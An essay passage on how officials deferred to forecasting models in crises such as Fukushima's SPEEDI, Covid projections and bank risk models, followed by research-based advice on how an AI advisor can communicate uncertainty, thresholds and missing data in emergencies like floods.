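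Direction mattered most on 15 March, when a large release drifted inland. Masamichi Chino compared the forecasts with readings from monitoring posts in *Verification! Predicted Information Provided from SPEEDI during the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident*. At 6:51 that morning, an emergency centre received a forecast of contamination to the north-west, and the contamination arrived there that evening. The hourly forecasts usually got the direction roughly right but ran up to three hours late, and they failed in nearly still air. The science ministry used a similar map to send a monitoring team straight to the north-west. Officials therefore trusted SPEEDI to guide radiation monitoring but not evacuation.

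The public had to wait about two weeks for the forecasts. *Science ministry admits failings in handling of SPEEDI data* reports that many residents had fled to areas under the plume by then. The government's Investigation Committee concluded that the forecasts could have helped people decide "when and where to evacuate more appropriately". But Chino notes that a separate inquiry for Japan's parliament found the forecasts of limited use for evacuation.

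Officials were wrong to give the forecasts no weight, because systematic monitoring began only on 15 March and they had little else to go on. But the parliamentary inquiry had reason to doubt the forecasts. Early that day the plume was moving south, so a family that looked at one hourly map and fled north-west would have been in its path by evening.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Record before the crisis | Stated uncertainty | Who relied on it | Lost in transmission | Direction of error | Could the outcome test it? |
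|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperial's Report 9, 2020 | None for this virus | Range for R0, but fatality interval not applied to deaths | Advisers and ministers, after weeks of hesitation | That 510,000 assumed no action | Spread too slow, hospital need too high | Inputs yes, no-action toll no |
| Omicron scenarios, 2021 | Earlier waves, but no published verification | Wide ranges, few probabilities | Ministers, for boosters and hospitals but not new restrictions | Some of the hedging | Too many deaths | Largely, since Plan B continued |
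| Gulf War casualties, 1990–91 | Past battles, few real tests | Ranges that assumed the Iraqis would fight | Army medical and personnel planners | Often the plan of attack assumed | Too many casualties | Partly |
| Fall of Kyiv, 2022 | No comparable war | Almost no probabilities | Forecasting crowds, probably; effect on arms supplies unclear | The word "could" | Ukraine too weak | Yes, within weeks |
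| Bank value-at-risk, 2007–08 | About ten years, mostly calm | A 99% threshold, with no limit on losses beyond it | Regulators and some bank boards | Weaknesses that regulators had listed in 1996 | Risk too low at many banks | Yes, daily |
| US stress test, 2009 | New | A rough chance for the scenario, no range for losses | Investors and regulators | Nothing obvious | Card losses about right, mortgage losses too high | Partly |
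| European stress test, 2010 | Little | "Not forecasts"; left out government default and deposit flight | Supervisors; investors less clearly | Nothing obvious | Irish banks too safe | Yes, for the Irish banks |
| DeepMind's hurricane model, 2025–26 | One full season of live checks by 2026 | Spread of up to 1,000 tracks | Hurricane Center forecasters, alongside other models | Little | Small, worse on intensity than track | Yes, after each storm |
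| Weather assistant without alerts, 2026 | None | Mostly none, even when instructed to disclose the gap | Nobody; these were test cases | The official alerts | Too calm in many alerts, too alarming on quiet days | Yes, against the alerts |
| SPEEDI, 2011 | No Japanese accident of this size | Direction only, doses unknown | Monitoring teams, not evacuation planners | The forecasts themselves, for two weeks | Direction about right, often late | Yes, against monitoring posts |

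People who deferred to the casualty forecasts prepared for too much harm, while regulators who deferred to value-at-risk prepared for too little. A general rule such as "discount alarming models" would therefore have helped in the Gulf but done damage in the banks.

### Is deference a reasonable response to worse judgement?

Under the formula for the best weight, one good reason to defer more to a model in a crisis is that people's own errors may grow faster than the model's. White and colleagues' argument that emergencies lower the standard of evidence is different, because an official who accepts it can act on a model they still doubt.

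The American stress test fits the error-based explanation best. Investors had been guessing at the banks' losses, but the supervisors had data on the banks' loans, so investors had good reason to move their estimates towards the official figures. The pathologists who had ten seconds per image may fit too, since they made more errors under the time limit and the AI did not.

Three cases do not fit the pattern of people relying more on a model when they know little themselves. Bank regulators committed to the models in 1996, long before the financial crisis. The Army's planners still expected 20,000 casualties after a month of bombing, which should have changed their minds. At Fukushima, officials knew about as little as they could have, yet they gave the model less weight.

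If people were comparing errors, we would also expect them to defer most to the models with the best records. Hurricane Center forecasters had the clearest evidence that a model was good, yet they hesitated to rely on its five-day tracks. Metaculus users put the chance of Kyiv's fall as high as 90% without a comparable record for such forecasts. The comparison is a little unfair because the hurricane forecasters are experts whose own judgement deserves weight. Still, the formula is better for judging whether reliance was sensible than for explaining why it happened.

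### Protection from blame

The historian Theodore Porter argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials adopt strict numerical rules mainly when outsiders distrust their judgement. A decision that follows from a calculation looks impersonal, so it is easier to defend. One of his main examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which developed formal cost-benefit analysis while rival agencies and other opponents were attacking its water projects.

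*Book review trust in numbers* (2024) explains that, on this view, a field's reliance on numbers is not a sign of its maturity. *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of the same book in Issues in Science and Technology, describes Porter's contrasting example of high-energy physicists, who depend heavily on what they know of one another as researchers. *The Greatest Number*, Triple Canopy's interview with Porter, raises a drawback of this protection, which is that professionals who make such rules may end up bound by them.

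Several cases in the table fit this pattern. In 2009, few investors believed what anyone said about the banks, so supervisors published a figure for each bank. The Basel Committee wrote a formula that it could apply to every bank. Graham Medley's worry about understating the danger of Omicron suggests that fear of blame can also influence the range an adviser gives.

In banking, pay may have mattered more than blame. *'A device for being able to book P&L'* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2013) draws on 114 interviews, 29 of them with modellers, to study the Gaussian copula, a family of models for estimating how likely loans or bonds are to default together. Banks used it to value CDOs. Of the five modellers who gave their view of it before the crisis, four were critical, including some who had helped to develop it. One said it did not deserve to be called a model.

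Nearly all the modellers kept using the copula, though they did not trust it, because their employers rewarded its use. A trader could claim the expected profit on a ten-year deal on the first day, and receive a bonus for it, but only if the bank's accountants accepted the valuation. They were more likely to accept one from the standard model. Risk controllers might also block a trade hedged using a different model. The study concerns the copula rather than value-at-risk, so it shows only that such motives existed in the same banks.

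The wish to avoid blame explains other cases poorly. In December 2021 ministers risked their reputations by keeping the pubs open when published projections ranged up to 6,000 deaths a day. The Kyiv forecasts involved almost no published calculation. Ignoring SPEEDI, a system built for nuclear emergencies, gave officials little protection from blame afterwards.

A defender of Porter could answer that a circle on a map is also an easily defended rule, and that the missing release data gave officials an excuse. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (2012) points out that people can play uncertainty up as well as down to suit themselves. But if fear of blame can explain both using a model and ignoring it, the table cannot test that explanation. Testing it would take evidence of what officials feared at the time, such as private notes.

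A simpler possibility for Fukushima is that the model did not give officials the information they needed. Rhodes and Lancaster (2022) argue in *Making pandemics big* that Covid models mattered in policy at least as much for how well they suited the moment as for how well they fitted the data. Ministers in March 2020 needed to know how fast the epidemic was growing, and the modellers gave them a doubling time. Japanese officials wanted estimates of radiation doses, but they got the direction in which the radioactive material would spread.

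### Distance from the model

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied how people judged the accuracy of American nuclear missiles for his book *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). The people who produced the accuracy figures knew how uncertain the figures were. Those who used the figures without producing them were more confident. The strongest doubts came from people committed to a rival weapon, such as Barry Goldwater, the 1964 presidential candidate, who supported bombers. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work of producing the figures, the line dips in the middle, and MacKenzie called this dip the "certainty trough". *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) presents it as a schematic pattern that several pieces of research suggest, not a measured curve.

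The graph is flawed because its horizontal axis mixes closeness to the work with politics, as the blog post *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007) points out. Goldwater's doubts may have come from his support for bombers rather than from his distance from the missile laboratories.

The trough fits what happened to the Covid Inquiry's figure of 23,000 deaths, which was an estimate in the full report but "established" in the summary. It also fits the buyers and packagers of mortgage CDOs. MacKenzie and Spears asked a senior figure at a firm that managed CDOs which correlation model it had used, and got a blank stare. The firm had no model of its own. Rating agencies had analysed the risk, and at least one had assumed a correlation of only 0.3 between similar mortgage securities. But not everyone who used the ratings believed them, and MacKenzie and Spears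 conclude that many people knowingly exploited the agencies' models to get high ratings for risky products.

The pattern was reversed at Fukushima, where SPEEDI's operators were confident in the system and the officials who received its maps doubted it. 6abc quotes one operator, Akira Tsubosaka, insisting that SPEEDI should have determined the evacuation zones. Similarly, in February 2020 Ferguson was more confident in a 1% fatality rate than the committees he advised. The users at the Hurricane Center probably know their models' weaknesses as well as anyone, because they measure every error.

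In climate science, too, the people closest to a model are not always the best at seeing its flaws. Myanna Lahsen observed and interviewed climate modellers for *Seductive Simulations?* (2005) and found that they were sometimes less able than users to spot their models' shortcomings. She also found it hard to distinguish producers from users.

A rival explanation is that the original estimates left out much of the uncertainty. The economist Charles Manski calls exact predictions that rest on weak assumptions "incredible certitude", and *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that economists often blame researchers' incentives for it. The table supports this explanation at least as well as it supports the trough. The Federal Reserve gave no range for its loss estimates, and Imperial gave an interval for the fatality rate but did not carry it through to its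 estimates of deaths. Even a careful reader could not have recovered those ranges from the headline figures without further work.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast of an epidemic can change the epidemic. *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (van Basshuysen, White and colleagues, 2021) describes how Imperial's model may have done so.

1. It changed the advice. SAGE had been listing options, but on 18 March, two days after it first discussed Report 9, it made a single firm recommendation to close schools. A graph of demand for intensive care towering over capacity may have persuaded some members.
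2. It changed policy, which moved the epidemic away from the no-action path.
3. It changed what people did. Those who saw the projections in the news may have cut their contacts by more than the rules required.

The effect on individuals is the most speculative, as van Basshuysen and colleagues admit, because people also react to case numbers. But it creates a problem for modellers, because one of the three inputs that most affected the model's results was how far distancing would reduce contacts. That reduction depends partly on how frightened people are, and the model itself may add to their fear.

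Van Basshuysen and colleagues would judge the model by the scenario closest to what the government did. Critics instead used the no-action figure and concluded that the model was too pessimistic. Van Basshuysen and colleagues suggest that this may have made ministers more reluctant in autumn 2020 to impose the short "circuit-breaker" lockdown that SAGE was urging on the basis of new modelling. If so, an unfair test of one model made ministers less willing to defer to the next one during the same crisis.

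Van Basshuysen and colleagues also argue that changing the outcome can count as a success. Suppose a doctor warns a patient that he will probably have a fatal heart attack within ten years if he keeps smoking, and he stops and survives. Nobody would call her a bad doctor because her warning did not come true. This is a fair defence of warnings, but an exaggerated warning might have made him stop too, so anyone who credits a model for its influence still has to ask whether it was roughly right. Van Basshuysen and colleagues themselves insist that modellers must never adjust a model to produce a desired reaction.

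In finance, a model's influence can make it look more accurate before it fails. MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity* describes the first day of trading on the Chicago Board Options Exchange in April 1973. Call options, which give the right to buy shares at a set price, were selling for 30–40% more than the price implied by a new formula, the Black–Scholes model. A trader using the model rang one of its inventors to complain that it was a joke. The inventor convinced him that the market was wrong, and he asked his firm for more money to sell the overpriced options. Trading of this kind helped to bring prices closer to the formula over the following years, so the formula matched prices partly because people used it. The paper also gives an example of the opposite effect, the crash of October 1987, in which hedging based on such models disrupted the price movements that the models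 assumed.

The influence of forecasts on events explains much less outside epidemics and finance. It may apply in part to the Gulf War, if fear of casualties changed the plan of attack, and to the American stress test, which made banks raise capital. But evacuating a county does not change a hurricane's course, and a radioactive plume follows the wind, so researchers could check both sets of forecasts directly. When Kyiv held out, everyone could see that the forecast of its fall had been wrong.

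Even in the epidemic cases, this explanation addresses why people find it hard to learn from a forecast, not why they first deferred to it. Without a clear test, people can keep trusting a bad model or ignoring a good one.

### Why these cases cannot give a rate

No single explanation fits all ten cases in the table, and with so few cases it would be easy to find a combination of explanations that did. The bigger problem is selection bias. Most of the cases are well known because something went wrong or people argued about them for years. Officials who quietly followed a sound model or ignored a useless one are rarely the subject of an inquiry.

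Studying only famous cases can suggest a pattern that does not exist. Suppose officials defer to a model in 40% of decisions, both in crises and in calm times. Suppose also that half of the decisions to defer in a crisis become famous, but only 5% of all other decisions do. Out of 100 crisis decisions and 100 calm ones, 28 will become famous, and 20 of those will be decisions to defer in a crisis. A reader of the famous cases would conclude that crises make people defer, although in this example crises have no effect on deference.

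SPEEDI is also famous, so adding it does not correct the bias toward famous cases. The cases can show that a particular mechanism is possible, as the bankers' bonuses do, or that a claim such as "people always defer in emergencies" is false, but not how often crises raise deference or by how much.

Testing whether officials defer more to models in crises would require a set of decisions selected without regard to their outcomes, from both quiet periods and crises, with the officials' own estimates from before and after they saw the model. Hurricane forecasting comes closest to providing this. Researchers could compare the National Hurricane Center's official forecasts with the models available before each deadline, and see whether forecasters moved closer to the models when a storm threatened land. They would still have to infer what the forecasters would have predicted without the models,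 because forecasters don't normally write that down first.

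## How an AI advisor should signal uncertainty in an emergency

Famous cases cannot show whether people in a crisis usually defer to models too much or too little, so developers can't fix the problem by making an AI advisor more cautious or more confident in every case. They can instead design its messages so that people can judge how much to rely on it. Sometimes the right decision depends on a single fact that the message could easily leave out.

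### A flood risk that looks too small to act on

A river is rising, and a family has to decide tonight whether to leave home. Counting money, trouble and danger together, leaving would do them 2 units of harm, and being at home in a flood would do them 20. If the chance of a flood is *p*, staying does 20*p* units of harm on average, so leaving is better whenever *p* is above 10%.

The best available model puts the chance of a flood at 5%. But the model relies on a river gauge upstream, and there is a 30% chance that the gauge has failed and is still transmitting an old, low reading. If it has, the chance of a flood is 30%.

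| | Gauge works | Gauge has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this | 70% | 30% |
| Chance of a flood if so | 5% | 30% |
| Contribution to the total | 3.5% | 9% |

The full probability is

0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 30% = 12.5%.

The average loss from staying is therefore 2.5, so the family should leave. If the advisor reports only the model's 5%, they will think the loss is 1 and stay. A range around the 5% would not help if it reflected only doubt about the rainfall, because the failed gauge is a structural problem, like the closed bridge missing from a satnav's map.

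The 30% chance of failure will often be a rough guess, but it doesn't need to be exact, because leaving is the better choice as long as the chance is above 20%.

A useful message might read: "Leave by 8 p.m. The chance of a flood at your home tonight is about 1 in 8. If a flood would be ten times as bad for you as leaving, it is worth leaving when the chance is above 1 in 10. The gauge upstream may have failed. If the council confirms before 8 p.m. that the gauge is working, the chance falls to 1 in 20 and you can stay. The latest official flood warning is below."

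### Lead with the action and its probability

The most relevant experiments are about weather. *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) argues for giving the public probabilities, and *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes three experiments of this kind in detail. In these, psychology students played the manager of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. On each of 120 nights they could spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $6,000 penalty if it froze, so salting was cheaper on average whenever the chance of freezing was above about 17%.

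Everyone saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature. Some also saw the chance of frost, and others saw a recommendation from a computer that applied the 17% rule correctly. These are the results for the 150 students who saw the more accurate forecasts first:

| Shown with the temperature | Expected loss per night, beyond the best possible | Trust in the forecast (1–5) | Nights left unsalted when the risk was 17–23% |
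|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $330 | 2.1 | 51% |
| Recommendation | $293 | 2.2 | 51% |
| Chance as a percentage | $223 | 2.6 | 65% |
| Chance as days out of 100 | $205 | 2.8 | 54% |

Probabilities clearly improved decisions overall. The recommendation alone did not significantly reduce losses, although anyone who followed it every night would have made perfect choices. In a second experiment, explaining the rule behind the recommendation did not increase trust or lower the expected cost of people's decisions. In a third, people who saw both the recommendation and the probability did better than those who saw only the temperature. LeClerc's conclusion that the combination works best is plausible, but no group in that experiment saw the probability without the recommendation.

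When the risk was just high enough to justify salting, students who saw a percentage usually left the roads alone (last column of the table). In the third experiment they did so on 60% of such nights, even though the computer recommended salting. The family by the river might make the same mistake, because a 12.5% risk is above the 10% threshold but sounds small. Stating the threshold beside the probability might help, though none of the three experiments tested that combination.

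When the students saw a run of poor forecasts first, the probabilities no longer improved their decisions, even after the forecasts got better.

The main objection to opening with a recommended action is that the right action differs from person to person. If the family includes a frail grandmother, leaving might cost them 4, which would raise their threshold to 20% and make staying the better choice. LeClerc suspects that people ignored the computer partly because its advice was based on somebody else's tolerance for risk. The problem is harder for an official deciding for a whole town, since any threshold weighs some people's safety against other people's losses. ALLEA's *Academies Encourage the European Commission to Adopt a Careful and Ethical Approach* (2025), which announced a review by European scientific advisors of AI in crisis management, advises against referring morally difficult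 trade-offs to an AI tool. An AI advisor can follow this advice by stating the costs it has assumed, so that people can substitute their own.

### Use numbers, not vague warnings

Communicators often worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first experiment, people read a short report on unemployment, tigers or global temperature. Some who read about unemployment saw only the estimate of 1,484,000 people out of work. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

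Across the three topics, average trust in the number was 4.5 out of 7 with no uncertainty stated, 4.3 with a range and 3.5 with the sentence. Only the sentence reduced trust significantly. When the team pooled its four online experiments, ranges lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and explicit verbal statements lowered it by 0.55. Ranges had almost no effect on trust in the people behind the number. The fifth experiment put a range around the unemployment rate in a live BBC News article, and the 1,531 participants trusted the figure about as much with the range as without it.

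These results are reassuring about the effects of honesty, but less so about whether people understand how uncertain a number is. In the second experiment, people noticed that a range was given, but halving or doubling its width made no significant difference to how uncertain they thought the number was. Adding the word "estimated" conveyed no uncertainty. The figures also described the recent past rather than an immediate danger, and no one had to act on them. Some loss of trust would also be desirable when an estimate is poor.

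Vague warnings can even backfire. In an experiment in *Uncertain About Uncertainty*, participants saw some temperature forecasts with a note that the forecaster had low confidence. Between 32% and 41% of them made riskier choices with the note than without it, depending on how widely the forecast varied. Perhaps they took the note as permission to ignore the forecast. The flood message avoids this by making clear that the uncertainty raises the risk, since a failed gauge makes a flood more likely.

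*U-Lens* (2026) cites similar findings for language models, from studies in which the way a model worded its uncertainty changed people's trust, their reliance on its answers and how well they did a task. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that people rely too much on a model that sounds sure when its answer is doubtful, whatever language they use.

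### Where the probability should come from

A language model will usually state its confidence as a percentage if asked, but that percentage may be unreliable. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) tested eleven models released in 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models gave their answers an 88% chance of being right, but 79% were right.

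The gap between confidence and accuracy depended heavily on difficulty. On easy tests the models were usually underconfident. On one hard task, guessing a person's age at death to within a year, they put their chance of success at 34% when it was about 10%. If confidence responds only partly to difficulty, it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones, and emergencies produce hard questions. Models built to reason before answering did much better, with an average confidence of 53.5% and an average success rate of 54.2% across all the lifespan questions. But there are excellent published tables for lifespans, which don't exist for a new infection.

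ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, found large differences between models. They scored 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, using the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% scores 0.1875, and lower is better. The two best models scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, at 0.105. Five models did worse than the guesser. This score rewards knowing the answers as well as calibration, so it somewhat flatters models that know a lot.

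Models overrate their own answers, which is part of the problem. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open-weight models a question and an answer, varying only whether the answer appeared as the model's or the user's. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked about confidence. Developers can therefore present a model's answer as if the user had written it, then ask the model how likely the answer is to be right. This reduced overconfidence without retraining, though the models tested were fairly small.

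A much stronger model's estimates were further off on a much harder task. In August 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, removed 13 that were already solved or badly stated. For the remaining 87, the model put its chance of success at 61.7% on average. It solved nine, which is remarkable but only 10.3% of them.

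The estimates were still useful for ranking the problems. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had given at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. The way it chose the problems probably exaggerates its overconfidence, because a list of the problems that look most solvable will include many whose difficulty the model has underestimated. Similarly, if an official in an emergency asks an AI advisor for the most promising of fifty plans, the advisor could pick one whose difficulty it has underestimated.

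An AI advisor should normally pass on a probability from a system with a verified record, such as a hurricane ensemble or a flood model, and name that system. Its own confidence is better used to decide which answers a person should check first. A new kind of crisis may have no verified system, and if the advisor gives no number, people must rely on their own guesses, which could be worse. A rough figure, with a plain statement that nobody has tested it, seems better than none. The advisor can also give the threshold for acting without estimating the risk, since a family that knows to leave when the risk is above 1 in 10 can at least ask whether it seems higher than that.

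### Name the data the system cannot see

The best models in ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test gave low confidence on questions they obviously could not answer, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. A missing river reading is harder to spot, because the question looks ordinary and the model may have no sign that anything is absent. Developers also cannot rely on instructing the model to disclose such gaps, since the weather assistant without alerts mostly failed to follow that instruction. The program that fetches the gauge data can check the age of the last reading and insert a fixed sentence when the reading is too old.

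An AI advisor will always lack some data, such as the state of the drains or whether the neighbours have sandbags. It should mention a gap only if filling it could change the decision, as the gauge reading could.

Even when missing data matters, people can do harm by discarding everything else because of it, as Japanese officials did when the SPEEDI maps lacked radiation doses. An AI advisor that warns about missing data should therefore also say what is still usable: "We don't know how much radiation there is, but the wind is carrying it north-west."

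### Report disagreement between models

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, studied how 348 people used advice from one, three or five AI advisors. Participants made a prediction, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, then saw the advisors' answers and could change their own. Each advisor was right 70% of the time. In two of the three tasks, participants made more accurate decisions with three advisors than with one, but five brought no further improvement.

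In the income task, people who disagreed with a panel of three switched to its answer 84% of the time when it was unanimous and 44% of the time when it was split two to one. Unanimity also made them worse at resisting the panel's mistakes. When they were right and the panel's majority was wrong, they kept their own answer about 21% of the time against a unanimous panel and about 60% of the time against a split one.

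How much weight they should have given unanimity depends on how independent the advisors were. Three independent advisors who are each right 70% of the time will be right about 93% of the time when they agree. If the three always make the same mistakes, they will still be right only 70% of the time. These advisors all came from a single set of models trained on the same 500 cases, so the true figure was probably between the two. An advisor that reports agreement between models should also report what the models have in common. For example, if three flood models all use the suspect gauge, the advisor should tell the family before they take comfort from the agreement.

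Showing people disagreement can also be unhelpful. When five advisors split three to two, seeing their answers did not make people significantly more accurate. Someone given only a list of conflicting numbers has to work out what they mean for the decision, which is the hardest part, and has no time to do it. It would be better to say whether the disagreement affects the decision. If three models give 12%, 15% and 30%, the family can ignore the differences, because all three are above the threshold. If they give 4% and 15%, the message should explain why they differ, for example that only one of them includes the rain still to come.

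### Say when the advice expires and what would change it

Suppose somebody can check the gauge before the family has to leave. If it works, they stay, at an average cost of 1, and if it has failed, they leave, at a cost of 2. The average is

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3,

compared with 2 for leaving at once. The check is worth up to 0.7 to them, or about a third of the cost of evacuating. They should wait for it if waiting is safe, and leave if the road may close first. They can work this out only if the advisor tells them which fact matters and how long they have.

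The evidence for putting expiry times on advice comes from past crises, such as the Gulf War, in which the Army had an outdated casualty forecast, not from experiments. In a flood, a chatbot's answer can stay on a screen or be shared as a screenshot long after the river has risen, so it needs an expiry time more than a broadcast does.

Frequent updates may also lead a family to stop listening if it has to pack, unpack and pack again. One remedy is to set a lower threshold for withdrawing advice than for giving it, for instance by advising people to leave when the risk reaches 10% but withdrawing the advice only once it falls to 5%. Some families will then leave unnecessarily.

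### Separate forecasts from scenarios

Now suppose the mayor can open a relief channel, which would cut the risk from 12.5% to 4%, and there is an even chance that the mayor will do so. The family cannot control the channel, so they need a forecast that averages the two possibilities, which is about 8% and below their threshold. The mayor needs to know the risk with and without the channel open. An advisor that gave the mayor the 8% instead would be assuming an even chance of a decision the mayor has not yet made, and might make opening the channel look unnecessary.

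An advisor should give probabilities for what the user cannot control and a separate scenario for each option the user can choose. The Omicron modellers gave ministers a scenario for each policy, but no probabilities for how severe the variant was.

An AI advisor may not know whether a family or a mayor is asking, and finding out takes time. It can often avoid having to ask by giving an estimate for each condition, such as "about 12% if the channel stays closed, 4% if it opens." This answer takes a family slightly more work to interpret, but it is much safer for a mayor.

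### Point to the official source

The weather assistant gave no false reassurance in the main test when it had the official alerts, so an AI advisor that refers someone to an official source should include the warning and when it was issued. If it only says "Consult your local authorities", a frightened person has to search for the warning.

Official guidance for human communicators supports several of these practices. In its manual on crisis and emergency risk communication, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advises officials to speak early, give people something useful to do and admit what they do not yet know. In its 2017 guideline on communicating risk in public health emergencies, the World Health Organization recommends giving explicit information about uncertainties, including what is known and unknown at the time. Both organizations were writing mainly for institutions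 that communicate publicly. An AI advisor can usefully tailor its message to one household, but meteorologists and other experts won't see that message and so can't catch its mistakes.

The European advice focuses more on which tasks to give AI than on how it should word its answers. ALLEA's announcement says that AI performs best on standardised tasks with plenty of data, such as monitoring for floods and wildfires, and is poorly suited to new situations without suitable training data. On that view, an advisor could reasonably give a probability for an ordinary river flood but should be far more hesitant about the first week of an unknown disease.

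AI developers also ask their models to be honest about uncertainty. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec say a model should express uncertainty when doing so would or should affect what the user does, especially when the stakes are high. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks for calibrated confidence even where this conflicts with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. It also requires Claude to refer people to emergency services when life is at risk, regardless of instructions from the business using the model. These principles are sensible, but they do not set a numerical standard of calibration that outsiders could check, as they can check a hurricane track forecast.

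An advisor following Anthropic's rule also has to decide what to do when the official source seems wrong, as the loudspeaker announcements in the World Trade Center were in 2001. If it has good evidence of a danger that officials have missed, it should say so and give the official position alongside its own. It should be much more reluctant to say that an official warning overstates the danger, because officials may have information it lacks, and because for the family by the river a missed flood is ten times as bad as a needless evacuation.

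### Do caveats delay action?

These additions lengthen a message and could make people hesitate. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to this worry. In the study, 16 hospital staff saw an AI system's forecasts of how many nurses a ward would need, with and without shaded bands for uncertainty. The bands lowered people's confidence in their decisions from 5.0 to 3.9 out of 7. Many participants also misread the bands, even though a button on the screen explained them. When asked to pick the days with the least uncertain forecasts of care demand, participants averaged 0.38 on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1.

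But the staff identified the days that needed action almost as well with the bands (0.94) as without them (0.96). The study did not measure delay, and with 16 participants and no emergency, it is inconclusive. It does suggest that a shaded band is a poor way to show uncertainty to a busy person.

Short messages probably lose little, as the robots' brief explanations in the simulated evacuations suggested. *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (Quan and Chin, 2026) reports two experiments, each with 54 people, in which a language model summarised the notes people made while comparing two options. The summaries made people more accurate and more confident, and brief, gist-only summaries were associated with more efficient use of the evidence than detailed ones. If a message puts the action first, someone who reads only the first five words still knows to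 leave.

### Hedging that protects the developer

A caveat may do more to protect the developer legally than to help the user. Michael and colleagues quote a standing notice to users: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The notice is true, but it appears with good and bad answers alike, so it cannot help users tell them apart.

Suppose that 100 of an advisor's 1,000 answers are wrong. A warning on every answer doesn't help the reader tell which ones are wrong, since each still has a 10% chance of error. If the advisor instead flags 150 answers, including 60 of the wrong ones, then 40% of the flagged answers are wrong, compared with about 5% of the rest. A reader with only a few minutes for checking can then start with the flagged answers.

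Developers cannot foresee every user's circumstances, and a general notice does little harm. A greater danger is that fear of blame will distort the advice. If a developer expects lawsuits over missed floods but none over needless evacuations, its safest policy is to tell everyone to leave at a risk of 2%. The family would then accept a loss of 2 to avoid an expected loss of 0.4. Publishing how often the advisor missed a danger and how often it raised a false alarm would make both kinds of self-protection easier to see.

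### One advisor for millions

Suppose a million households ask for advice during a flood, and each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong. If each household uses a different advisor and the advisors' errors are independent, about 100,000 households get bad advice in every flood. If they all use one system that makes the same mistake for everyone, there is a 10% chance that they all get bad advice and a 90% chance that none do. The average is the same, but rescue services that can help 150,000 households would cope with every flood in the first case and be overwhelmed in about one flood in ten in the second.

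Even correct advice can cause trouble when a whole valley follows it. If everyone leaves at 8 p.m., the road jams and the harm from leaving rises above 2. The advisor would then be changing the event it was predicting, as trading systems do when they all sell at once. Its developers would need to agree with local officials on who leaves when, which is another reason to connect the advisor to official warnings.

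One advantage of a shared system is that developers can correct an error for everyone within minutes of someone noticing it. Outsiders are more likely to notice errors if the system's assumptions are public, as the loss rates in the 2009 bank stress test were. For example, a hydrologist who knows that a million messages depend on one gauge can go and check it.

PreventionWeb's *Artificial intelligence in emergency and crisis management* lists two recommendations from the European advisors that directly address this risk. The first is to inventory the AI tools that public agencies already use, which could reveal, for example, that twenty flood offices depend on the same model. The second is to train staff on tools that do not use AI, so that they can still read a river gauge when the shared system is wrong or offline.
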